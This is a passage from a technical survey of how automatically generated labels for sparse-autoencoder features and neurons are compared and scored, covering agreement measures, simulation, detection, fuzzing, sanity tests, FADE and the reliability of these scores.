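Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. In the example, each label gives "active" 2% of the time and "inactive" 98%, so $p_e = 0.02^2+0.98^2=0.9608$. Kappa is then $(0.964-0.9608)/(1-0.9608)$, or about 0.08.

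Kappa depends on how common each answer is, so a value from one setting may not carry over to another. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) classifies SAE features as semantic or not from their weights, and reports an average kappa of 0.83 between these results and a language model's judgements. The classifier labelled half the features in the sample semantic, which makes chance agreement 0.5, so a kappa of 0.83 corresponds to 91.5% raw agreement. Two other labels could agree equally often when one of them predicts activity on only 1% of texts. If the second label contradicts 8.5% of the first one's "active" predictions and 8.5% of its "inactive" ones, kappa is only 0.16.

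Kappa also needs a fixed set of answers. It works for predictions of "active" or "inactive" and for sorting tasks. In DECODE, for example, three experts assigned features to diagnostic categories with kappas between 0.481 and 0.663. Kappa can't be applied directly to free-text labels, because there is no list of possible labels from which to calculate chance agreement.

To compute a shuffled-label baseline, a researcher compares one labeler's label for each feature with the other labeler's label for a different, randomly chosen feature. The average similarity of these mismatched pairs measures how much agreement comes from shared vocabulary and style. Only similarity above that level is evidence that the labelers agree about particular features.

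Huang and colleagues used a baseline of this kind when they tested labels against neurons. They measured F1, which is high only if a label covers most of the texts that activate the neuron and few that don't. Labels scored 0.56 on average with their own neurons and 0.00 with random ones. The researchers also tried predicting from a learned weighted sum of 16 neurons with similar labels. The average F1 rose to 0.73, but 16 random neurons did almost as well, at 0.69.

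### Repeat disagreement

A labeler can give the same feature different labels on different runs. Suppose two labelers each write "legal documents" on half of their runs and "the word 'party'" on the other half. If a researcher runs each once, their labels will differ half the time, even though the labelers behave identically. Researchers therefore need to measure how much each labeler's labels vary between runs, or its repeat disagreement, before they can attribute a difference in labels to a difference between labelers.

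Part of this variation is deliberate. The language model in *LINE* (2026), a paper on a labeler for image models, chooses each word by random sampling because it kept proposing the same concepts when it always took the most likely word. Other variation comes from the choice of activating examples. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations of AI models, describes measuring variation either by counting how often repeated runs give identical explanations or by averaging the similarity between runs.

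Van der Ben and colleagues provide the figures needed for such a baseline. Using SAE features from two language models, they changed one part of the pipeline at a time and measured the average similarity of labels for the same feature. The labelers were Gemini Flash and GPT-4o-mini.

| What changed | Pythia-160M: cosine | Pythia-160M: BERTScore | Apertus-8B: cosine | Apertus-8B: BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
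| Only the wording (paraphrases) | 0.942 | 0.924 | 0.949 | 0.924 |
| The random draw of examples | 0.892 | 0.874 | 0.878 | 0.864 |
| The labeler | 0.853 | 0.849 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| The text collection | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.824 | 0.832 |

When Gemini Flash paraphrased labels under instructions to preserve their meaning exactly, the cosine still fell to 0.942, which is a practical ceiling for agreement. On Pythia-160M, drawing new examples for the same labeler lowered the cosine by a further 0.050, and changing the labeler lowered it by 0.089. One labeler's disagreement with itself was therefore more than half as large as the apparent disagreement between labelers. Taking the examples from a different text collection changed the labels slightly more than changing the labeler did, though some features may really behave differently on text such as computer code.

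This comparison is only approximate. The two labelers received the ten most activating texts, while each random draw took ten from the top hundred, so the draws may have varied more than ordinary reruns would. The figures also lack a shuffled baseline, and the embedding model, E5, tends to give even unrelated texts a similarity of 0.7 or more. A cosine of 0.853 could therefore be strong agreement or not much better than chance. High similarity also doesn't guarantee stable scores. Five nearly identical labels for one feature had simulation scores from −0.177 to 0.729.

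### A consensus score for several labelers

With three labelers, a researcher could average the three pairwise similarities, but a long label with several parts may match another label in one part and differ in the rest. The consensus score that Kim and colleagues use in DECODE handles this by comparing phrases.

Kim and colleagues split each label into phrases, convert the phrases into embeddings and group similar ones into clusters. If labeler $e$ wrote $p_e$ phrases, each has weight $w_{e,j}=1/p_e$, so every labeler has a total weight of 1 however much it writes. The score of cluster $k$ is

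$$S_k=\frac{|E_k|-1}{N-1}\sum_{(e,j)\in C_k}w_{e,j}$$

where $N$ is the number of labelers, $C_k$ is the set of phrases in the cluster and $|E_k|$ is the number of labelers that contributed to it. With three labelers, the fraction in front is 0 for a phrase that only one of them wrote, 1/2 if two wrote something similar and 1 if all three did. The feature's consensus score is the sum over clusters divided by the number of labelers:

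$$S_{\text{consensus}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_k S_k$$

Suppose that for the "party" feature one labeler writes "legal documents", a second writes "language from contracts" and "a formal tone", and a third writes "the word 'party'". The second labeler's phrases have weight 1/2 each, and the others have weight 1. If "legal documents" and "language from contracts" form a cluster and nothing else matches, that cluster scores

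$$\frac{2-1}{3-1}\times\left(1+\frac12\right)=0.5\times1.5=0.75$$

The other two phrases score 0 because each is alone in its cluster. The consensus score is therefore 0.75/3 = 0.25.

If the second labeler had left out "a formal tone", the cluster would have scored 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the feature 1/3. Adding a detail that no other labeler mentions lowers the score, even if the detail is correct.

The formula has a simple meaning when every labeler writes one phrase. A cluster of $m$ labelers then contributes

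$$\frac{1}{N}\cdot\frac{m-1}{N-1}\cdot m=\frac{m(m-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

which is the proportion of all pairs of labelers that fall within the cluster. The consensus score is then just the share of pairs that agree. In the shortened example, one pair out of three agrees, which gives 1/3.

The score also does not correct for chance, so three labelers that describe every feature as "text" would have a perfect consensus. The result depends on how the labels are clustered. A stricter similarity threshold would separate "legal documents" from "language from contracts" and reduce the score to 0. Kim and colleagues recognise that labelers may agree because they share biases, and they check the labels with separate prediction tests.

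The three labelers were Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. For each feature, Llama received 20 examples from across the range of activation strengths. The GPT and Gemini labels came from Neuronpedia, where the models had received different inputs. A low consensus score could therefore result from differences in the inputs as much as from differences between the models.

### Why generic labels agree cheaply

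Labelers can agree more often by using vague labels. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, calls it descriptive collision when many features have the same label. McCann analyzed the labels that a human expert had given to 722 SAE features from two language models for an earlier project. The expert used only 235 distinct labels, and 82.1% of the features shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared 101 times.

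The expert noted that some features with that label are active in algebra, some in scientific text and some in several languages. Each label may be true, but a reader can't tell from the labels how the features differ.

McCann measures the loss in bits. Identifying one feature out of $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits, or 9.50 for 722 features. If $n_a$ features have label $a$, the label provides on average

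$$I=\log_2 N-\sum_a\frac{n_a}{N}\log_2 n_a$$

bits. In this collection the labels provide 6.65 bits, leaving 2.85 bits of uncertainty, the equivalent of choosing among about seven equally likely features.

These figures probably don't apply to whole SAEs. The most common labels nearly all concern grammatical number and gender, so the features are more alike than a random sample would be. McCann expects labels written by language models to collide more often but did not measure this. Exact matches may be rarer, since language models often write long sentences, while the expert's labels averaged three words. Many of those sentences could still mean much the same thing.

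McCann proposes a discrimination score that tests whether a label distinguishes a feature from similar ones. For a feature $f$ with label $E$, it takes the $k$ features whose activity overlaps most with that of $f$, a set called $\mathcal{D}(f)$. For each such feature $g$, it samples pairs of texts: $t^+$ activates $f$ but not $g$, and $t^-$ activates $g$ but not $f$. A language model $J$ reads the label and estimates the probability that $f$ is active on each text. The score is the share of pairs that it ranks correctly:

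$$S_{\text{disc}}(f,E)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{g\in\mathcal{D}(f)}\mathbb{E}_{(t^+,t^-)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{J(t^+,E)>J(t^-,E)\}\Big]$$

Suppose $f$ is active on plural nouns in algebra and $g$ on plural nouns in recipes. The label "plural nouns" fits both "the matrices commute" and "chop the onions", so a model given only that label has to guess which text activates $f$, and the label will score around 0.5. The label "plural nouns in algebra" should score close to 1. (The formula as written counts ties as errors, so a model that gives both texts the same probability would score 0.) If two labelers agree on a label that scores 0.5, we learn little from their agreement about how $f$ differs from $g$.

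With eight similar features and four pairs of texts for each, McCann estimates that the method takes roughly 32 times as much computation as an ordinary detection score. The method is still a proposal, without experimental results. A low score could mean that the label is poor, or that two features do nearly the same thing, in which case no label could separate them reliably.

McCann's alternative, which takes less compute, divides a label's detection score by the number of features with that label. "Plural nouns" would lose 99% of its score. But a labeler could avoid the penalty without adding information by writing "nouns in the plural" for some of those features.

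### Making labels easier to compare

Semantic regexes reduce variation in wording by restricting how a labeler may write. Boggust and colleagues designed this small language, loosely modelled on the search patterns programmers use. The pattern `[:symbol color:]` matches the exact string "color", `[:lexeme color:]` also matches forms such as "colors" and "coloring", and `[:field color:]` matches members of the category, such as "red". A labeler can limit a pattern to a context, put patterns in sequence or join alternatives with a vertical bar.

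Boggust and colleagues measured repeat disagreement on five features per layer from an SAE on GPT-2 Small. They had GPT-4o-mini write five labels for each feature, each from a different random sample of examples. Semantic regexes were identical 33.6% of the time, versus 12.2% for a natural-language method based on OpenAI's and 0.0% for one based on Paulo and colleagues' method.

Label length explains part of the difference. Across a larger set of features, the median label had 41 characters for semantic regexes, 55 for the OpenAI-style method and 139 for the other method. Two labels that long will rarely be identical, even if they mean the same thing, so the 0.0% match rate is better evidence of the limits of exact match than of complete disagreement.

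Restricting labels to semantic regexes seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Boggust and colleagues tested 100 features per layer in each of three SAEs, using six measures of how well a label fits its feature. They describe semantic regexes as on par with natural language overall, although their statistical test showed that regexes were no more than 5% worse for only some combinations of measure and SAE. In their user study of 24 AI experts, people given the regex distinguished activating from non-activating phrases at least as well as people given ordinary language for 9 of 12 features.

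More consistent labels can also mean more collisions. Two features in different layers of Gemma-2-2B both activate on the token "Advertisement". Their ordinary labels differ, but they share the semantic regex `[:symbol Advertisement:]`. Boggust and colleagues count this as a success because it helps researchers find redundant features. By McCann's definition it is a collision, because a reader can no longer tell from the label which of the two features it describes.

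The language also doesn't give each pattern a unique label. One run may produce `[:symbol fruit:]` and another may add the capitalised form as an alternative, because the rules don't specify whether capitals matter. A label can easily express two meanings, as in `[:field clothing:]|[:field Ernest:]`, but the labeler tends to produce a long, incoherent list of alternatives for features with many tangled meanings.

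## How is a label scored by simulation and by cheaper tests?

Two labelers can agree on a label and both be wrong, so researchers also test how well a scorer can predict the feature's real activity from the label. The tests differ mainly in how detailed the prediction has to be.

### Simulation

The most demanding test is simulation, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. The scorer, originally GPT-4, reads the label and a text, then predicts each token's activation on a scale from 0 to 10. Each prediction is an average of the whole numbers from 0 to 10, weighted by the probability the scorer gives each. If it gives 6 and 8 a 50% chance each, the prediction is 7.

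The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real activations $a_i$ and the predicted ones $\hat a_i$:

$$r=\frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (\hat a_i-\bar{\hat a})^2}}$$

The bars stand for averages, and the sums run over the pooled tokens of all the test texts. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real activations, and 0 means there is no linear relationship between them.

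Suppose the "party" feature responds to the word in its legal sense and weakly to a few words nearby. On a six-token text, the numbers might be:

| | The | party | must | give | written | notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted from "the word 'party'" | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Predicted from "legal documents" | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The real activations average 2 and the first set of predictions averages 1. Putting the deviations from these averages into the formula gives 36/√(48 × 30), or 0.95, for "the word 'party'". The same calculation for "legal documents" gives 12/√(48 × 14), or 0.46. Doubling every prediction would change neither score, because correlation measures how closely the predictions rise and fall with the real activations, whatever their overall level.

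The feature is inactive on a second text, "Our party starts at seven tonight". Given the label "the word 'party'", the simulator again predicts 6 on "party", while given "legal documents" it predicts zero on every token. Over all twelve tokens in the two texts, both labels score 0.60. Adding the second text removes the first label's lead, so a simulation score depends on the test texts as well as the label.

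Most of the original labels scored poorly. OpenAI labeled all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, and just over 1,000 of the labels, about one in 300, scored at least 0.8. Neurons are seldom active, so random texts contain few activations to predict, and OpenAI therefore also used "top-and-random" test sets, which mix the most activating texts with random ones. Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), report an average top-and-random score of 0.147 for neurons in layer 10. Scores were lower in later layers and in larger models. Chen later sampled 400 neurons from OpenAI's published data and found an average of 0.160.

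OpenAI also searched for directions that would be easier to label. The search alternated between writing a label for a direction and adjusting the direction to fit the label's predictions. In layer 10 these directions scored 0.718 on average, higher than about 98.5% of neurons. The same labeler got high scores on these directions, which suggests that many neurons scored low because they were harder to label. But the search selected directions for their scores, so it doesn't show that the model uses them.

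Correlation was a substitute for a test that OpenAI considered better but too expensive. In ablation scoring, researchers replace a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measure how much the model's output changes:

$$1-\frac{\text{average change in output with simulated activations}}{\text{average change in output with the neuron fixed at its mean}}$$

The change is measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which here measures how much the model's probability distribution over the next token differs before and after the replacement. A score of 1 means that replacing the neuron with the simulation doesn't affect the output, and a score of 0 means that the simulation does no better than a constant. OpenAI found that correlation was a reasonable proxy for this score.

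### Detection, fuzzing and embedding scores

Simulation takes a lot of compute because the scorer has to predict the feature's activation on every token. A fast version gets all the predictions from one prompt, but it needs probabilities that the providers of leading closed models don't release. Without them, simulation requires a separate prompt for each token.

In 2024 the research group EleutherAI proposed two tests that take less compute than simulation, detection and fuzzing, which treat the label as a yes-or-no classifier. It reasoned that most SAE features are inactive on nearly all text, so predicting whether a feature is active captures most of its behaviour.

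In detection, the scorer sees five snippets at a time and says which ones fit the label. The score is usually balanced accuracy:

$$\tfrac12\big(\text{share of activating snippets accepted}+\text{share of non-activating snippets rejected}\big)$$

Random guessing scores 0.5. Paulo and colleagues use 100 activating and 100 non-activating snippets. They take ten of the activating snippets from each tenth of the range of activation strengths, so a label that describes only the strongest examples can't score well.

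In detection, the scorer doesn't have to find the active token, so a label can score well by identifying the right kind of text. The scorer still has to use some judgement. In the prompt's worked example, the label is "Words related to American football positions, specifically the tight end position". The sample answer counts a snippet about a tackle and a guard as a match but not one about a defensive end, though the label gives no reason to treat them differently.

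In fuzzing, each snippet has some tokens marked, and the scorer checks whether every marked token fits the label. This rewards labels that identify the right tokens. For the "party" feature, the same contract clause might appear once with "party" marked and once with "written" marked. A scorer can identify the correct marking from the label "the word 'party'" but not from "legal documents", because both words are in a legal document.

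However, this depends on where the wrongly marked snippets come from. EleutherAI's original version put wrong marks in activating texts, as in this example. In the fuzzing runs stored on Neuronpedia, which Chen examined, the wrongly marked snippets are texts on which the feature is inactive. "Legal documents" could do well there, since the scorer need only reject text that isn't legal. (Chen also found that the number of marks can give the answer away without the label.)

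Embedding scoring uses a small model to turn the label and the snippets into embeddings, so no language model has to answer questions. The score is the AUC, which here is the chance that a random activating snippet is closer to the label than a random non-activating one. Sharing a topic with the activating texts therefore raises a label's score. Paulo and colleagues also tested a surprisal score, which measures whether a language model predicts activating texts better when given the label than when given a generic placeholder.

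They estimated the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 snippets each, with Llama 3.1 70b as the scorer for everything except embedding. They also compared the scores with human ratings:

| Score | What the scorer has to do | Cost per 100,000 features | Spearman correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predict every token's activation | $3,600 (one prompt) or $18,700 (token by token) | 0.60 |
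| Fuzzing | Check marked tokens | $676 | 0.69 |
| Detection | Sort whole snippets | $588 | 0.59 |
| Embedding | Compare the label and snippets | $50 | 0.32 |
| Surprisal | Predict the text with and without the label | Not given | 0.34 |

Spearman correlation compares rankings, so these figures show how closely each score's ranking of the labels matches the human ranking. The raters judged 81 labels on a total of 700 snippets, choosing among four options from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation of the tokens". That top option probably favours scores that work on tokens, such as fuzzing. With only 81 labels, fuzzing's lead over simulation could also be due to chance, though the much lower figures for embedding and surprisal are less likely to be.

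Scores for the same label often disagree. Across 800 labels, fuzzing had a Spearman correlation of 0.75 with simulation, but detection had only 0.44. One label, about verbs that link a subject to additional information, scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The feature was mostly active on "is". The scorer classified a marked "is" as a linking verb, but almost any snippet contains a linking verb, so the label didn't help identify the snippets where the feature was active.

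Fuzzing can also be too easy. A label about web addresses containing query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing and 0.19 on simulation. In fuzzing, the scorer only had to tell marked addresses from other marked text, while in simulation it had to work out which part of each address activated the feature. Embedding scoring works poorly for features that activate on grammatical words. A label about logical operators and conjunctions scored 0.73 on simulation because the scorer identified the word "plus". It scored only 0.43 on embedding, since sentences containing "plus" can be about any topic.

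Typical scores also differ between scoring methods. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose, 2025) reports average scores for SAEs on four small language models, which ranged from 72% to 81% for fuzzing, 67% to 76% for detection, and 0.28 to 0.35 for simulation. An ordinary label can therefore score 0.3 on simulation and 70% on detection.

### One framework for many scores

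A label can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that activates on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" covers every activating text but also many others, while "'stop' after 'don't'" fits only activating texts but misses those with "won't". A score may penalise only one of these errors.

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) introduces a framework called NeuronEval and shows that almost every published score compares two lists of numbers. The activation vector $a$ records how active the feature is on each input, and the concept vector $c$ records how much the label applies to that input. The entries in $c$ can come from people, annotated data or a language model. In simulation, they are the scorer's predictions, and the score is the correlation between $a$ and $c$. When people check whether a label fits the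 images that most activate a neuron, they supply $c$ for those images only.

If both vectors contain only zeros and ones, $|a|$ is the number of inputs that activate the feature, $|c|$ is the number that fit the label and $a\cdot c$ is the number that do both. Three common comparisons are

$$\text{recall}=\frac{a\cdot c}{|a|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{a\cdot c}{|c|},\qquad \text{IoU}=\frac{a\cdot c}{|a|+|c|-a\cdot c}$$

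Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label, and precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the feature. IoU (intersection over union) is the overlap ratio from the previous section, applied to a label and a feature instead of to two labels.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a neuron that detects pets. There are six images, showing a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The neuron is active on the first three, so $a=(1,1,1,0,0,0)$. The label "dog" has $c=(1,0,1,0,0,0)$, which overlaps with $a$ in two places. Its recall is 2/3, its precision is 2/2 and its IoU is 2/(3 + 2 − 2), or 2/3. The other labels work the same way:

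| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

If the correct label for a feature is "pet", "animal" gets the same recall, and "dog" and "cat" get the same precision. Only IoU scores "pet" above all three. If one labeler wrote "dog" and another "animal", the first would score higher on precision and the second on recall, although neither label is right.

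### Two sanity tests

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this example into two tests for scores. Both start from a correct concept vector and damage it. The missing labels test changes a random half of the ones to zeros, which imitates a label that is too narrow. The extra labels test adds ones at random until there are twice as many, which imitates a label that is too broad. A reliable score should fall in both tests. To pass, it had to fall by more than 0.001 on over 90% of neurons, in experiments on real networks and in simulations of ideal neurons.

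A calculation shows why so many scores fail. Suppose a feature is active on 10 of 10,000 texts, always with strength 1, and the correct label fits exactly those ten. Every score in this table is 1 for the correct label:

| Score | Half the labels missing | Twice as many labels | Result in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.50 | 1.00 | Fails extra labels |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.50 | Fails missing labels |
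| Balanced accuracy | 0.75 | 0.9995 | Fails extra labels |
| AUC (label predicts activity) | 0.75 | 0.9995 | Fails extra labels |
| Inverse AUC (activity predicts label) | 0.9998 | 0.75 | Fails missing labels |
| Mean activation difference | 0.9995 | 0.50 | Fails missing labels |
| IoU | 0.50 | 0.50 | Passes |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | Passes |
| Correlation | 0.71 | 0.71 | Passes |

Mean activation difference is the feature's average activation on inputs that fit the label minus its average on those that don't. Balanced accuracy barely falls when the label covers twice as many texts, because the ten false alarms are a tiny share of the 9,990 inactive texts. Oikarinen and colleagues found that most of the failing scores likewise have trouble when activations are rare, as they are for SAE features. Cosine similarity and AUPRC (the area under a curve of precision against recall) also passed.

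Full correlation passed the extra labels test, but correlation on top-and-random samples failed it. Top-and-random sampling takes half of the 50 test inputs from the most activating ones and picks the other half at random. If 0.1% of all texts carry an extra label, 25 random texts have about a 2.5% chance of including one, so the score usually stays the same when the label becomes too broad. This flaw affects simulation as OpenAI ran it, and Oikarinen and colleagues think it explains why Huang and colleagues found low F1 scores for labels with very high simulation scores.

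Detection has the same problem when its non-activating snippets are chosen at random. Few of them contain the word "stop", so they rarely show that the label "the word 'stop'" is too broad.

Damaging labels at random is artificial, but Oikarinen and colleagues got essentially the same results when they replaced concepts with real broader categories. They also tested the scores on neurons with known functions, such as those in a classifier's final layer, which each stand for one class. They measured how consistently each score ranked correct labels above incorrect ones, on a scale from about 0 (guessing) to 1. Correlation reached 0.88, cosine 0.87, AUPRC 0.84 and IoU 0.81, while recall reached only 0.67 and top-and-random correlation 0.66. A follow-up, *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025), uses crowdsourced raters to test labels on more than the most activating inputs.

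The missing labels test matters most for features with several meanings. If a neuron is active on both cats and cars, the label "cat" covers only part of its concept. The label still gets a perfect score on precision. It also gets one on any test that generates pictures of cats and checks whether they activate the neuron, because such a test includes no pictures of cars. CoSy, Kopf and colleagues' comparison of image labelers, uses generated images with inverse AUC and mean activation difference, and both metrics fail the missing labels test.

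### FADE: separating a bad label from a bad feature

A single low score doesn't show whether the label or the feature is at fault. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) uses four scores together, each between 0 and 1, to find out.

Clarity measures whether the label is precise enough to produce texts that activate the feature. A language model writes texts that fit the label, and FADE compares the feature's activations on them with its activations on random natural texts. The score is $|2\,\text{AUC}-1|$, which is 0 if the activations don't separate the two groups of texts at all and 1 if they separate them completely.

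Responsiveness uses only natural texts. FADE selects texts across different levels of activation, and a language model rates whether each one expresses the concept clearly, partly or not at all. FADE discards the partial cases and applies the same formula to the rest.

Purity uses the same ratings to measure whether strong activations belong exclusively to the concept. It is the average precision

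$$\text{AP}=\sum_j (r_j-r_{j-1})\,p_j$$

where $p_j$ and $r_j$ are the precision and recall when only texts above the $j$-th activation threshold count as active. (FADE treats the activations as predicting the concept, so its precision is the share of active texts that fit the label, which NeuronEval calls recall.)

Suppose a feature labeled "legal documents" is active on ten legal texts and ten birthday invitations, and inactive on 180 texts about other things. Ranked from strongest activation to weakest, the active texts alternate between invitations and legal texts, starting with an invitation. Only purity reveals that the feature also responds to invitations. It is exactly 0.5, because at each legal text in the ranking, half of the texts so far are legal. Responsiveness is 0.94, because the legal texts still activate the feature more than nearly all the others. Clarity should be high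 too, since newly written legal texts would activate the feature.

Faithfulness measures the feature's effect on the model's output. FADE multiplies or sets the feature's activation to various strengths while the model writes, and a language model judges how many of the continuations express the concept. If $R_0$ is the share with the feature switched off and $R_{\max}$ the highest share at any strength, then

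$$\text{Faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0}$$

An increase from 10% to 40% would score 0.3/0.9, or 0.33. The formula ignores features that suppress a concept, and FADE doesn't check whether the altered text still makes sense. A feature can score low on faithfulness and still have a label that accurately describes the inputs that activate it.

Puri and colleagues describe four patterns:

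| Pattern | Example | Likely problem |
|---|---|---|
| Low clarity, high responsiveness and purity | "Belt" for a feature active on "under someone's belt" | Imprecise label |
| Low purity, though the label captures the main concept | A feature with other, unrelated meanings | Polysemantic feature |
| Low clarity and low purity | A feature active on "each" and many unrelated words | Feature too mixed for its label |
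| Low responsiveness and low purity | A label much broader than the feature | Label too broad |

The belt example shows how a label can score low on clarity but high on responsiveness. A language model given the label "belt" may write about leather belts, which don't activate the feature. But if most of the rated natural texts that mention a belt use the idiom, the label still fits the activating texts well. The feature itself is fine, and a better label would raise the clarity score.

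This seems to happen often with SAE features. Puri and colleagues used the same labeler for neurons and SAE features on Gemma-2-2b. The SAE features had higher average purity than the neurons (0.69 vs. 0.61) but lower clarity (0.57 vs. 0.67). The SAE features were more specific, but their labels often weren't precise enough to match. Clarity fell further, to 0.46, in an SAE with four times as many features.

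Puri and colleagues examined labels for Llama-3.1-8B neurons from a labeler that other researchers had trained on labels with high simulation scores. The 10% of labels with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse than average on purity.

Low purity is harder to interpret than the table suggests, because a label that is too narrow can cause it even when a feature has one meaning. Suppose a feature is active on all legal documents and its label is "contracts". Contracts activate the feature, so clarity is high, but court filings activate it just as strongly and reduce purity. Conversely, a polysemantic feature could get high purity in FADE if its label covers all of its unrelated meanings, such as "contracts or birthday invitations". To interpret a low score, a researcher has to read the strongly activating texts that don't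 fit the label. Court filings would show that the label is too narrow, while birthday invitations would show that the feature has a second meaning.

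## Can a score settle which label is right?

When two labelers disagree about a feature, scoring both labels and keeping the higher-scoring one works only if the gap between the scores comes from what the labels mean. The choice of test texts, the wording of the labels and the design of the test can also create or hide a gap.

### How repeatable are the scores?

In their experiments on label similarity, van der Ben and colleagues also scored the labels on simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. They varied one thing at a time: the text collection (four options), the random draw of activating examples (five), the labeler (two) or the wording of the label (the original and three paraphrases). Each experiment covered up to 267 features, and Gemini Flash did all the scoring.

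They measured reliability with the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC):

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

Here $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance due to stable differences between features, and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance in a single feature's score when the pipeline changes. An ICC near 1 means that a feature that scores well once will score well again, while an ICC near 0 means that the first score barely predicts the second. By convention, values below 0.5 are poor and values of at least 0.75 are good. In each cell below, the first figure is for Pythia-160M and the second is for Apertus-8B.

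| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.028 / 0.155 | 0.151 / 0.414 | 0.076 / 0.018 | 0.122 / 0.110 |
| Draw of examples | −0.021 / −0.049 | 0.178 / 0.071 | 0.349 / 0.162 | −0.010 / −0.078 |
| Labeler | 0.568 / 0.435 | 0.747 / 0.846 | 0.295 / 0.129 | 0.480 / 0.289 |
| Paraphrase | 0.860 / 0.930 | 0.824 / 0.926 | 0.240 / 0.267 | 0.650 / 0.849 |

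An estimated ratio of variances can be negative, even though the true ratio can't. This happens when scores for the same feature differ at least as much as scores for different features do. The negative values therefore mean that simulation and purity had no measurable reliability across draws.

Rewording a label barely changes its simulation score, but drawing new examples changes which features score highest. In Pythia-160M, the ten features with the highest simulation scores in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another draw no more than chance would predict.

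Part of this instability looks like an artefact of the experiment. The average simulation score across Pythia-160M features was 0.522 in the third draw and −0.124 in the fifth. Different random examples for each feature shouldn't move an average over more than 200 features that far. On Apertus-8B, the third and fifth draws again had the highest and lowest averages, 0.459 and −0.128. Something common to all the features in a draw, perhaps the arrangement of the test texts, probably moved their scores together.

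A shared shift like this would cancel out if a researcher scored both labels in the same draw. But the shift doesn't explain all of the instability. A rough calculation from the published averages and standard deviations suggests that removing it would raise the ICC only to about 0.12 on Pythia-160M and 0.04 on Apertus-8B. It is also somewhat unclear what the experiment measured, because the simulation prompt printed in the paper asks for one prediction per text, not one per token, and token-by-token simulation may be steadier.

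Detection looks much more dependable across labelers, with ICCs of 0.747 and 0.846, meaning that a feature gets a similar score whichever labeler named it. That doesn't help much in choosing between labels, because the two labelers may have done equally well, or the test may be too coarse to tell their labels apart. The test used ten activating and ten non-activating texts with yes-or-no answers, so changing one answer moves the score by 0.05. On Pythia-160M, Gemini Flash's labels averaged 0.643 and GPT-4o-mini's 0.637, while on Apertus-8B, GPT-4o-mini's averaged 0.623 and Gemini Flash's 0.617.

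Fuzzing did worst on paraphrases, where a good score should change least. If rewording a label changes its score this much, one label could score higher than another because of its wording alone. However, the average fuzzing scores here were between 0.51 and 0.57, hardly better than guessing and far below the 72% to 81% that Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose reported for other SAEs. The result may be due more to this version of the test than to fuzzing in general.

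### Similar labels with different scores

One Pythia-160M feature, number 13746, shows what a reader might face. Van der Ben and colleagues labeled it five times, each time from a different draw of examples (the paper cuts some of the labels short):

| Label | Simulation | Detection | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Academic paper sections like Abstract and Introduction" | −0.316 | 0.600 | 0.778 |
| "Formal or technical documents, including scientific paper abstracts, legal" | 0.401 | 0.650 | 0.250 |
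| "Technical questions or discussions, often from forums" | 0.707 | 0.600 | 0.556 |
| "Formal or technical documents, such as academic papers" | 0.451 | 0.500 | 0.476 |
| "Technical discussions, problem-solving, or academic content" | −0.155 | 0.650 | 0.276 |

The label for forum questions has the highest simulation score, the label for sections of academic papers has the highest purity score, and two other labels tie for the highest detection score. Comparing these scores isn't fair, since each label's score comes from its own draw. But a reader who compares the scores of two labels from different papers is doing the same thing.

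The labels have an average cosine similarity of 0.883, which is typical for labels from different draws, yet their simulation scores span more than a full point. Similarity can't reveal this spread because it depends only on the labels, while a score also depends on the test texts. Of the five nearly identical labels mentioned earlier for another feature, three have the same printed wording, but they scored 0.729, 0.251 and −0.008 on simulation.

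### High scores without reading the label

Test items can also contain clues that give away the right answers. Chen looked for such clues in the fuzzing runs that Neuronpedia stores for 500 features of an SAE on GPT-2 small. Each run has 20 activating and 5 non-activating texts, all with some tokens marked.

The clue is the number of marks. In an activating text, the software marks each token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that text. In a non-activating text, it marks a fixed number of random tokens, equal to the average number of active tokens in the activating texts, rounded up. That average includes weakly active tokens below the 30% threshold, so the non-activating texts usually have more marks, 3.6 on average compared with 1.9.

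Suppose every activating text has four active tokens, two of them strong. The activating texts then have two marks each and the non-activating texts have four. A rule that answers "no" for any text with four marks and "yes" for the rest gets every item right without using the label. On the stored runs, a rule of this kind reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the labels.

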